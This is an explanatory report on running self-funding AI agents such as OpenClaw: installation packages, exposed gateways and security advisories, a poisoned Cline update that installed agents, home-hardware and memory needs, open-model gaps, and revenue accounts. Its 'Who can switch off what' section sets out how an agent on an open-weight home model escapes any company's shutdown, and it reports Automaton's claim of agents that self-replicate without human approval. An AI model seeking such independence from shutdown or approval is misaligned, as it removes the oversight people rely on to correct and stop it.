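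As OpenClaw has developed, some of the skill needed to run an agent has moved from its users to its developers. The installer in version 2.0, released on 31 August 2026, looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models already on the computer, configures what it can and leaves out settings that a newcomer does not yet need. According to OpenClaw, the team had planned only to simplify installation and rebuild the browser interface, but the work kept growing. The release had 933 contributors and more than 16,000 code changes. 虎嗅 reports that, according to the team, making an agent for non-technical users required rewriting how the program handled memory, permissions, secret keys and work in the cloud.

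Companies made similar claims for their own packages. In April Tencent announced ClawPro, a version for businesses, and promised a working agent in ten minutes, according to the technology news site DoNews. An agent can even be installed on a computer whose owner never asked for one. Krebs on Security recounts how an attacker got an official update of Cline, an AI coding assistant, to include an instruction to install OpenClaw. The update put OpenClaw agents on thousands of computers.

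The packaging argument seems correct for starting an agent. A package brings the task down to rung 1, and it mostly excludes people who cannot pay or do not want an agent.

### What a package leaves out

This argument may not extend to self-sustaining agents, because commercial packages are assistants designed for a person who is present. At a Baidu event that Reuters attended, an employee ordered coffee by voice, and the agent took almost two minutes to get the order ready for payment. That delay is tolerable for a customer who is there to step in when something looks wrong. Makers have also been adding controls as their products mature. According to 虎嗅, Codex now assesses the risks of a task before carrying it out and stops if they look too great. Some of these stops would permanently halt an agent meant to run for months without its operator, since nobody would be there to let it continue.

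Users can still give an assistant a commercial task, and many wanted to. Wang, the content director, asked his new agent to find a way to make money from articles on WeChat, and found a ten-page manual when he got home. Bai Yiyun, who attended Zhipu's class, hoped to start a side business in retirement. She had heard of people using agents to pick stocks and open online shops, but told Reuters she did not know whether they made a real profit.

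Any number of people can install a packaged agent, but if 100,000 of them use it to sell the same service, they compete for the same customers and each copy earns less than the original did. Projects such as Automaton have tried to package a self-funding agent anyway, and their success depends on how much the agents can earn.

The objection's other half is that whoever supplies a package can take it away. How far this is true depends on where the agent runs:

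| Way of starting | Example | Skill needed to start | Who, apart from the owner, can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual installation on one's own computer | OpenClaw in early 2026 | Rung 2 | The model's provider, if the model is hosted |
| Packaged installer on one's own computer | OpenClaw 2.0 | Rung 1 or 2 | The model's provider, if the model is hosted |
| One-click installation on a rented server | OpenClaw on Tencent Cloud | Rung 1 | The cloud company, and the provider of a hosted model |
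| Fully hosted agent | Kimi Claw, ArkClaw | Rung 1 | The company that runs the service |

This dependence became expensive for many users in the spring. Most OpenClaw users ran their agents on Claude, according to 虎嗅, and many paid through an ordinary Claude subscription. Anthropic changed its terms in February to forbid using subscriptions this way, and on 4 April it told customers that subscriptions no longer covered use through OpenClaw and similar tools. Users could buy extra usage at a discount or pay per request through the API, but either option at least doubled the cost of running an agent. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, later said that tuning the program so closely to one company's models had been his own strategic mistake.

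But this happened both to people who had installed OpenClaw by hand and to those who had used a package, because both groups relied on a hosted model. A package doesn't have to rely on one, since OpenClaw 2.0 can also connect to an open-weight model on the user's own machine, where no provider can withdraw it.

The objection therefore describes today's commercial products well, but it doesn't show that a package must have these limits. One capable group could publish a package that ran on users' own computers and that nobody could recall. Each user would need a computer able to run the model, and would have no company to look after the agent. Fully hosted products require the least from their users, but they are also the easiest for a company to shut down.

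### Exposed installations

Many people have started agents that they did not secure. OpenClaw's gateway is supposed to accept commands only from the computer it runs on, but if its owner opens it to the internet without a password, strangers can reach it. According to Krebs on Security, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly warned that they could then read the agent's whole configuration, including every password and key it uses, and change what the owner sees of its messages.

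O'Reilly found hundreds of such installations in a cursory search. China Innovation Watch put the worldwide number at more than 40,000 by 9 March, around the time China's industry ministry issued a warning. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper proposing a way to classify agents, cites reports of about 500,000 internet-facing installations in late March. More than 30,000 of these had serious security risks, and attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 through known flaws. The increase from hundreds to half a million is partly due to more thorough searching and looser definitions.

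An installation can face the internet and still require a password, so the 500,000 figure is not a count of mistakes. About 6 percent of those installations had serious risks, and about 3 percent were open to known attacks. Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of all operators made mistakes, because such a search normally misses a laptop behind a home router.

The people responsible may not have been beginners. *ASTELD* lists three causes: errors in setting up Docker (a tool for running programs in isolated containers), installation on cloud servers, and the user's deliberate choice. A complete novice is unlikely to be using Docker. Someone who knows just enough to run a server can make a mistake that isn't possible when running an agent on a laptop. But one-click cloud installation lets novices run agents on servers too.

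Keeping the gateway private did not make an agent safe either. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a flaw in early versions that let an attacker take control if the owner clicked one malicious link. The program trusted any request that appeared to come from the same computer. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day.

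Installing updates promptly helps close known security holes, but an update can also break things. On 24 March, according to DoNews, a new version of OpenClaw disabled many plug-ins, including the one that connected it to WeChat. An owner who updated at once might lose their only way to reach the agent. Weighing that risk properly against the risk of waiting takes rung 3 skill. Because a self-funding agent holds money and may have nobody watching it, the stakes are higher than for an assistant that sorts email.

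Any mistake or safeguard built into a package reaches every copy. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of OpenClaw and five packaged relatives, including QClaw, Kimi Claw and ArkClaw, that found significant vulnerabilities in all six. Zheng and colleagues offer non-technical users an add-on that applies safer settings automatically, but choosing add-ons is also risky. They cite a study of 67,453 submissions to OpenClaw's public library of skills, in which three security scanners agreed on only 0.69 percent of the skills that at least one of them had flagged. If specialist tools disagree this much, a beginner is unlikely to be able to tell a safe skill from a dangerous one.

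The best-known mistake is opening the gateway to the internet without a password. OpenClaw 2.0 blocks any change that would do this before it takes effect, according to 虎嗅. This protects a novice who has never heard of a gateway, but only if the new version is installed. An owner who lost interest in April and left the agent running on a rented server probably hasn't installed it.

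## What hardware an agent needs

An agent's own software needs very little hardware. OpenClaw mostly passes text back and forth, which an old laptop or a cheap rented server can do. The model does the heavy computing, so the hardware an operator needs depends on where the model runs.

### Three arrangements

An operator can run the framework on a cheap machine and pay a provider for a hosted model. They can also run an open-weight model themselves, either on their own computer or on rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic.

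| Arrangement | Cost | Rung | Capability | Who, apart from the operator, can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap computer or server, hosted model | $12–40 a month at the very least; $15 a day for the OpenLife agents | 1 or 2 | The best models on sale | The model's provider, and the cloud company if the server is rented |
| Open-weight model on rented GPUs | Roughly $50–100 a day for one GPU, $400–800 for eight | 3, or higher for several servers | About 3 to 6 months behind the best, on enough GPUs | The cloud company |
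| Open-weight model on one's own machine | Nothing up front for some owners, $2,500 or more for others; about $2 a day in electricity | 2 with a package, 3 without | About 6 to 12 months behind the best, possibly more | No AI or cloud company |

The $12–40 figure is converted into dollars from Yuan Guoxing's estimates for a basic server and a cheap Chinese model. The GPU figures are based on $2 to $4 an hour per data-centre GPU, roughly the going rate in 2025. Rates in late 2026 could be quite different.

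Renting GPUs costs much more than using a hosted model because the renter pays for every hour, even when the agent is idle. A company that sells a hosted model shares each GPU among many customers and charges them only for the text they process. An agent on the OpenLife budget of $15 a day could afford about 63 cents an hour, well below the assumed hourly rent for a single GPU.

Rented GPUs also take more skill. Somebody has to choose the machine, install the software that serves the model and restart it when it crashes, which is rung 3 work. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports on a survey of developers by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Of those who used open models, 51 percent got them into production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap more to tooling and trust than to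 the models' performance. The gap would probably be wider among ordinary adults than among developers.

Running a model at home has become easier. Microsoft's Foundry Local runs coding agents on developers' own hardware (Meswani, 2026, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*), and OpenClaw 2.0 looks for local models during installation. With tools like these, someone on rung 2 can probably get a model working at home. Choosing a version of the model that fits the computer and leaves room for long tasks is harder.

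### Memory for the weights

Whether a computer can run a model usually depends on its memory. The processor reads the model's weights again for each token it produces, so the weights need to be in fast memory. On most gaming computers, this is the graphics card's own memory, known as VRAM.

The memory for the weights is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

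The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8 because a byte is eight bits. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and people who run them at home commonly compress them to 4. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 13.5 GB, which can fit on a gaming card. Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, needs about 525 GB, which requires a server with several data-centre GPUs.

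Actual files are somewhat bigger than the formula predicts, because compression usually leaves the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision and stores some extra data. ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026) lists the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at about 20 GB, where the formula gives 15.5 GB, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at 20.9 GB instead of 17.5 GB. With the same overhead, a 27-billion-parameter model would take 16 to 17 GB. The extra few gigabytes make it too big for a 16 GB card, a common size.

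Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. Beam, from the company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). All 501 billion have to be available, because the set changes from one token to the next and nobody can tell in advance which parameters will be needed. At 4 bits each, they take about 250 GB of memory, compared with 11.5 GB for the 23 billion used per token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time and still needs around 500 GB, according to the blog Intelligibberish (2026).

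An operator can keep most of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and pass them to the graphics card as needed, but this is slow. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 6* (2026) says that a heavily compressed GLM-5 can run this way at under ten tokens a second on a 24 GB card with 300 GB of ordinary memory. Very few home computers have that much memory. An unattended agent could tolerate the slow speed better than a person waiting for an answer, and at five tokens a second it could still write 432,000 tokens a day. Speed would matter mainly if customers wanted the work quickly, or if the agent had to read a lot of text before each step.

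A mixture-of-experts model is more useful at home when the whole model is small. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, has about 26 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports a speed of around 200 tokens a second on two RTX 3090s, which are older gaming cards.

At the other extreme is Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models of 2026, which anyone can download but few people can run. Its weights take up about 1.56 TB even when stored at roughly 4 bits each, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more GPUs for serving it, which would cost $3,000 to $6,000 a day at the prices assumed above. The makers of vLLM, a program for serving models, give a lower minimum of eight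 very powerful GPUs.

### Working memory for long tasks

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. When it writes a new token, it uses the earlier ones. To avoid processing them again each time, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every earlier token in each layer that uses all the earlier tokens. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text.

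If a model has 64 layers, and each key and each value holds 1,024 two-byte numbers, which is a typical size, then each token takes 2 × 1,024 × 2 × 64 bytes of memory, or about 0.26 MB. At that rate, 100,000 tokens take 26 GB, more than the compressed weights of a 27-billion-parameter model.

Agents run into this problem more often than chatbots do. The record of tool results grows with every pass through the loop, and a long job can easily fill 100,000 tokens. If the cache no longer fits, the framework has to shorten or discard some of the record, and the agent may lose information about what it has already tried.

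Newer designs need less memory. In Qwen3.8-27B, a popular home model from Alibaba, only one layer in four looks back at every token, according to Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B* (2026). The other three use a method that doesn't need a growing store. On the same assumptions, 100,000 tokens take about 6.6 GB. Together with 16 or 17 GB of weights, that just about fits on a 24 GB card.

Better software can also reduce the hardware an agent needs. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 9* (2026) reports that a fix to the KV cache in llama.cpp, a program for running models at home, cut VRAM use by 40 percent. People running Gemma 4 got this saving without buying anything, days after the blog had called the model too slow for consumer hardware.

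### What compression costs

Compression rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, such as 16 at 4 bits. PrismML, an American company, compressed Qwen3.8-27B much further, making every weight −1, 0 or 1. ITHome's *约 1/9 体积保留 93.7% 编程能力* reports that this shrinks the model from 53.8 GB to 5.9 GB, small enough for an ordinary gaming card and some phones.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the compressed model solved 75.6 percent and the original 80.6 percent, by PrismML's own figures. The compressed model failed about a quarter more often, on 24.4 percent of problems compared with 19.4 percent.

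Small losses in accuracy matter more on long tasks. According to PrismML, errors in compressed models tend to build up until the agent drifts from its goal or repeats an action that has already failed. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes 37 percent of the time, and one that gets 98 percent right finishes 13 percent. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual drop is smaller.

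PrismML worked on this weakness. *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* says the company focused on interpreting tool results, adjusting after a failed step and keeping to the objective. An earlier version of the same size, released in September, scored 60.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 51.2 on AppWorld, a test of tool use. The November version scored 90.5 on AppWorld. So a few months of extra training recovered most of the performance lost to compression, at least on these tests, without requiring a bigger computer.

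### What people own

Valve, which runs the Steam games shop, publishes the best regular survey of home computers. The November 2026 shares below come from ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). The right-hand column uses the sizes worked out above.

| VRAM | Share of surveyed computers | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | A 27B model compressed to 5.9 GB, with room for about 30,000 tokens at most |
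| 12 GB | 20.8% | The same model, with room for about 90,000 tokens |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | The same model, with room for about 150,000 tokens; or a 26B model at 3 bits and a short context |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | A 27B model at 4 bits, with room for about 100,000 tokens |

The remaining quarter have other amounts. The 3-bit entry is for Inkling 2 Mini, which needs 13 to 15 GB at 3-bit precision, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される*.

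The share of gamers who can run a good model at home therefore depends heavily on compression. By the bare formula, a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on a 16 GB card, and about a fifth of surveyed computers have a card with at least that much memory. With realistic file sizes and a long context, the model needs 24 GB, and the share falls to about one in forty. With PrismML's version, the share rises to at least three-quarters.

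These survey figures are unreliable. Between October and November, the share with 16 GB apparently fell by more than nine points while the share with 8 GB rose by eight. People don't replace their graphics cards that fast, and certainly not with smaller ones, so ITHome's explanation that newer cards are spreading is unconvincing. In July, 25.9 percent of computers apparently had 16 GB, and TechRadar (2026) calculated from that month's figures that 36 percent had 16 GB or more. HotHardware attributed the 25.9 percent to a quirk in how Steam examines computers, because the most common cards had 8 or 12 GB. PC Gamer noted that Valve has also admitted misreporting the VRAM of some cards. The November figure of about a fifth fits better with the cards people are known to own.

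Steam users also have better hardware than most people. Many adults have only a phone or an office laptop without a separate graphics card, so the share of all adults who could run a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits must be well below the share of Steam users who could.

A model can also be kept in ordinary memory instead of VRAM. In the same survey, 37 percent of computers had 32 GB of ordinary memory, enough to hold Inkling 2 Mini or a similar model. The model would run more slowly there than on a graphics card, though it uses only 3 billion parameters per token, which helps. Recent Macs share one pool of memory between the main processor and the graphics processor, so an expensive Mac can hold a far larger model than a gaming card can. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best model that a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis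 Intelligence Index, a widely used average of several tests, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same.

### Prices and the memory shortage

An RTX 5090, the top gaming card, cost under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The card has 32 GB of VRAM, enough to comfortably run a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

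A memory shortage has since made cards like this harder to afford. In early 2026, UNIAN's *Steam показал среднестатистический компьютер ПК-геймера в 2026 году* (2026) reported that Nvidia was cutting production of 16 GB cards and had cancelled a planned series. By August, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026), the shortage was raising graphics card prices, especially for cards with more than 8 GB, which an independent agent needs.

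Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end vary widely. UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026) cites analysts at the financial company BNK who expect memory prices to drop sharply in mid-2027. Earlier forecasts had the shortage lasting until at least 2028, and the memory maker SK hynix had mentioned 2030.

Even so, a home machine can be cheap to run. Spread over three years, a $2,500 card costs about $2.30 a day. A computer that draws 500 watts around the clock uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $2.40 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The card and electricity together cost less than $5 a day, a third of the OpenLife budget. If the card cost twice as much, the total would be about $7. But the operator has to pay for the card before the agent has earned anything, and $2,500 would cover more than five months of hosted models at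 $15 a day. Somebody who already owns a suitable gaming computer avoids this upfront cost.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI compared open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three in its previous analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. This method counts the open model as caught up when the scores are close. If the open model must have a strictly higher score, the gap is six months.

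A more recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), gives a similar figure. It found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap can be wider on more specialised work, such as the cybersecurity tasks measured in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

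The real gaps are probably larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed labs sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. It also notes that companies that host open models sometimes serve them with bugs that lower their scores on private tests, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

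For a home computer, the relevant comparison is the best open model that fits on it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for an RTX 5090 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar lag in April 2026, when it judged that two small models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, had reached the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. The two models did better than some versions of GPT-5 on agent tasks, but much worse on a test of factual knowledge that also penalises invented answers (−42 and −45, against −10). An agent can look facts up, but only if it detects that it lacks them.

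By August, Qwen3.8-27B was close to much larger open models. It scored 52, one point behind the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Mozilla's September report, according to Tom's Hardware, put the best open model that fits on one GPU at only 40, 23 points below the top. Mozilla seems to have left Qwen3.8-27B out of that comparison, since a score of 52 would have changed the result. The gap between 40 and 52 shows how much the score of "the best home model" depends on a single release.

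### Whether home models can work unattended

A high score on an index doesn't mean a model can work alone for days, so the table gives scores on tests of longer computer work. Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks, and DeepSWE consists of software engineering problems.

| Model | Runs on a home computer? | Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal Bench 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 73.0 | 42.2 | 5.6 |
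| DaisyRose-27B | Yes | 75.5 | 46.2 | 12.0 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Yes | – | 48.2 | – |
| Beam | No | 80.1 | 44.4 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 81.0 | 44.0 | – |
| Kimi K3 | No | 88.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Perhaps, with 128 GB | 90.6 | 74.2 | – |

The last entry is a guess based on its predecessor, V4 Flash, which fits on a 128 GB MacBook after heavy compression. DaisyRose is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the company RadixArk trained further for coding.

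On DeepSWE the home models match GLM-5.2, a model nearly 30 times their size, and on the older Terminal Bench they are only a few points behind it. But the comparison favors the home models, because RadixArk published its own figures for DaisyRose and took the better of two runs, whereas outside testers scored GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Compressing the home models to 4 bits would probably also lower their scores.

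On the newer Terminal Bench 4.1, Qwen3.8-27B completed about one task in eighteen on the first attempt, and DaisyRose about one in eight. So a home model can score above 70 percent on one set of command-line tasks and fail almost all of a harder set. These scores don't measure the gap between home models and the best models, because the new test may be hard for every model.

Practical tests have also revealed failures that benchmark averages don't show. Inkling 2 Mini beat Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding tests, but Botmonster Tech reports that the first independent test of real coding work ranked Inkling lower because it read the code and then didn't edit any files. A programmer at the keyboard would notice this within a minute and ask again, but an unattended agent could keep reading all night without changing anything.

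METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a job a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's fit to METR's data puts the best closed models at 8 to 12 hours, with that length doubling every 5.5 months. If home models are 6 to 12 months behind those, they should manage jobs of roughly two to six hours by the same measure.

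Succeeding at long jobs only half the time is poor for a business, but an agent may not need to do long jobs. It could do many short ones, at which it succeeds more often, and check each before delivering it. On a home computer, retrying a job costs only electricity. So models that run on home computers seem good enough for an agent that repeats a short, well-defined task, but not yet for one that has to run a varied business for months without help. One of the OpenLife agents ran on a 26-billion-parameter model on a local machine, so a small model can at least keep an agent active, although the researchers repaired failures as they came up.

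In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider two of the largest open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. Someone with enough rented GPUs could run an agent on either model without relying on a model provider.

### Who can switch off what

In the first arrangement, a provider can cut an agent off by changing its terms, as Anthropic did in April, or by closing the account. The agent can continue if its operator connects it to another model.

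Switching providers is easiest if the agent uses an open-weight model that several companies host. If one closes the agent's account, another may sell access to the same model. Such models aren't expensive either. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, puts Kimi K3 at about half the cost of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent still needs some company to host the model, and it needs somebody to open the new account unless it can do that itself.

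An agent on rented GPUs doesn't involve a model provider, but the cloud company can shut the machines down. The company may not know what they are running, since an agent looks much like any other customer's program, but it will notice if the bill isn't paid.

No AI company can stop an agent that runs on a home computer, but the police, a power cut or anyone in the house who unplugs the computer can. The websites where the agent sells its work can also ban it, which might end its income without stopping the program.

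A company can't recall weights it has published, but it can restrict their use with a licence. @IT notes that Alibaba lets anyone use its 27-billion-parameter model commercially but restricts commercial use of a 2.4-trillion-parameter one. An agent that earns money with the larger model might break the licence, but Alibaba would have to sue the operator to enforce it. Companies have more control over future releases. RedMonk observes that they now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and Meta has moved from open models to a closed one. If other companies followed, existing independent agents would keep running but would fall further behind.

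### Whether hardware is a barrier

Hardware is no barrier for an agent that uses hosted models. It can run on the computer that most readers already own and use the best models on sale, but the company hosting the model can cut it off at any time. An operator can remove that risk by running an open-weight model instead. Renting enough GPUs for a strong one costs hundreds of dollars a day, which the agent would have to earn. A home machine costs far less to run, but the model is weaker and the agent depends on that one machine.

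The hardware needed to run a model of any given ability independently is getting cheaper. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calculates that the score of the best model on a 128 GB MacBook doubled about every 11 months. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on a single RTX 5090 in about 18 months. Qwen3.8-27B already comes close to GLM-5.2 on some tests, though probably not in all the ways that matter for long tasks.

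Whether an agent running on home hardware can support itself depends on the work it does. If a job needs only a fixed level of ability, such as sorting documents correctly, home models will be able to do it within a year or so of the best hosted models, and can then keep doing it indefinitely. But if customers always choose the best work available, a home agent will keep losing to hosted agents that are several months ahead, however good its own model becomes.

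## Whether an agent can earn its keep

An agent on cheap hardware can earn less and still cover its costs, but it still needs income. Most of the agents whose owners published accounts in 2026 earned less than they cost, and the owner of the agent with the best week brought in much of its audience. Agents do far better in tests where somebody else supplies the customers.

### The break-even condition

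According to Qu and colleagues, an agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period is at least equal to its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue over the period, and E[R] is its average across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The other terms are costs over the same period.

| Term | What it pays for | What makes it rise |
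|---|---|---|
| C_inf, inference | Calls to the model, or GPU time | Every pass through the agent's loop |
| C_tool, tools | Outside services the agent uses, including other models | Use |
| C_cloud, cloud | Servers and storage | Time, whether or not the agent sells anything |
| C_tx, transactions | Fees for cryptocurrency payments | The number of payments |
| C_retry, retries | Model calls and services wasted on failed attempts | Unreliability |

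Retries can cost an agent more than its other expenses. If an attempt at a job costs $2 and half of all attempts succeed, each finished job costs $4 on average. If only one in ten succeeds, the average rises to $20, and an agent that charges $10 per job loses money however many customers it has.

No term covers advertising or other costs of finding customers. Refunds, tax and freelance platform commissions are also missing, though an operator could subtract those from revenue.

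An agent can meet the condition and still run out of money, because the condition is about averages. Suppose an agent costs $3 a day and gets a $50 job once every 15 days on average. Its expected income is $3.33 a day, which covers its costs. But if jobs arrive at random and the agent starts with $50, it has about a one in three chance of running out of money before its first job. Starting with $150 cuts that to about 4 percent. So an operator who can afford a reserve has an advantage over one who can't, even if their agents are identical.

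### One agent's accounts

The agent sami, one of the six in the OpenLife experiment, published its accounts in a blog post, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. It spent its full budget of $30 a day on running its model. Its only income was $50 for building a bot for an early client in its second week, an average of about 63 cents a day over the 79 days.

At $50 a job, sami needed three jobs every five days to break even, and it got one in eleven weeks. Its spending was 47 times its income, so cutting costs would not easily have closed the gap. Its income of 63 cents a day comes to about $19 a month, which could just about pay for the cheapest server and hosted model. But an agent can do very little work on that budget, so sami would probably have earned even less.

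The figures are self-reported and look approximate. The $2,370 total is exactly 79 times $30, so sami probably multiplied its daily budget by its age in days instead of adding up its bills. At the $15 a day that Masumori and colleagues report, 79 days would have cost $1,185, which is still 24 times the income.

The $50 may not have come from an outside customer either. If the later $5 book sale was the agents' first income from outside the researchers' own tasks, then the early client's job was one of those tasks, and sami had earned nothing from strangers when it wrote the post.

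It had tried five ways of finding work or readers. The programming site dev.to banned its account after about 30 days of regular posting, and Zenn, a Japanese equivalent, suspended it. samiopenlife reports that neither gave a reason. Another site, Qiita, limited how often it could post. On NEAR Agent Market, a marketplace for AI agents, clients rejected every bid. A listing on ClawGig brought no jobs.

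The bans were only part of sami's problem. It also found no paying customers on NEAR Agent Market and ClawGig, which were willing to list an agent.

### Attempts that earned more

The owner of an agent called Earendel gave it $50 in February 2026 and told it to earn $750 to buy its own computer. *I gave my AI agent $50* (2026), the owner's account on the forum Indie Hackers, reports net revenue of $880.30 within seven days. Earendel wrote, designed and sold collections of prompts for chatbots, built a website and set up its own sales tracking.

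Earendel had earned just over $25 by the fifth day. It earned nearly all the rest over the next two days, with single sales of up to $185 for products that buyers could have had for $12 or less. The owner thinks people were "voting for the experiment" as well as buying a PDF. If so, the next agent to try this will find it harder, and it may become impossible after many others have tried.

The owner also did much of the work of reaching buyers. A Reddit post by the owner drew more than 200,000 views on the second day, and downloads jumped. They also set up OpenClaw, solved CAPTCHAs, uploaded files, approved tweets and accepted or rejected the agent's ideas. The account doesn't include model costs. At OpenLife's $15 a day, $880 would have paid for about 59 days, but the owner spent most of it on the computer.

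Qu and colleagues cite another self-reported success, in which an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, so the agent made a profit only if a post cost less than that to write and publish. The income also depended on a platform willing to pay for so many automated posts.

The boldest claim came from the developer Sigil Wen, whose project Automaton appeared in February 2026. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, Wen presented it as the first AI that pays for its own existence, improves itself and replicates without human intervention. His system, Conway Terminal, lets agents pay for services in cryptocurrency and act online without human approval. Wen argued that AI is now limited by a lack of permission rather than a lack of intelligence, because the internet is built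 for human users.

Cryptoast gives no revenue or cost figures for Wen's agents, so the announcement is evidence that an agent can hold and spend money, but not that it can earn back what it spends.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the project, arguing that widening the distance between people and AI systems is bad for the world. He said Ethereum exists to free people, not to release something that pursues its own ends while people are no better off. He also pointed out that such agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both highly centralised companies. An operator could avoid that dependence by using an open-weight model, though it would be less capable. His other objections are about whether anyone should build such agents, and would apply even more strongly to a profitable one.

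People who publish stories like these usually have something to promote. Earendel's story advertised its shop, sami's post asked for donations and linked to its book, and Wen was launching a product. Someone who loses $200 on an agent has much less reason to write about it, so the published successes probably make agents look more profitable than they are.

### Freelance projects

Controlled tests avoid this selection. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from 240 real freelance projects, mostly bought from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and product design. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average cost was $633.

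An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes a project if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Its automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 45.6 percent of failures involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and 35.7 percent involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. Some submissions had more than one fault.

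The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since raised the best published score to 15.8 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for the same model. The results don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents may now do better. Some of the increase probably comes from giving the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, a second agent to criticise their work and a larger budget.

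The agent works on each project without help, but only after people have found the client, agreed the price, collected the files and written a complete brief. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that need contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession.

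As a rough check of the break-even condition, the table multiplies each model's pass rate by the average project price of $633. This assumes that the projects a model passes are typical in price.

| Model | Projects passed | Spending limit per project | Expected revenue per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 |

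Expected revenue is close to the spending limit, and above it for Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach, so actual spending was lower. An agent that could attempt every project and be paid for the ones it passed might therefore cover its model costs today.

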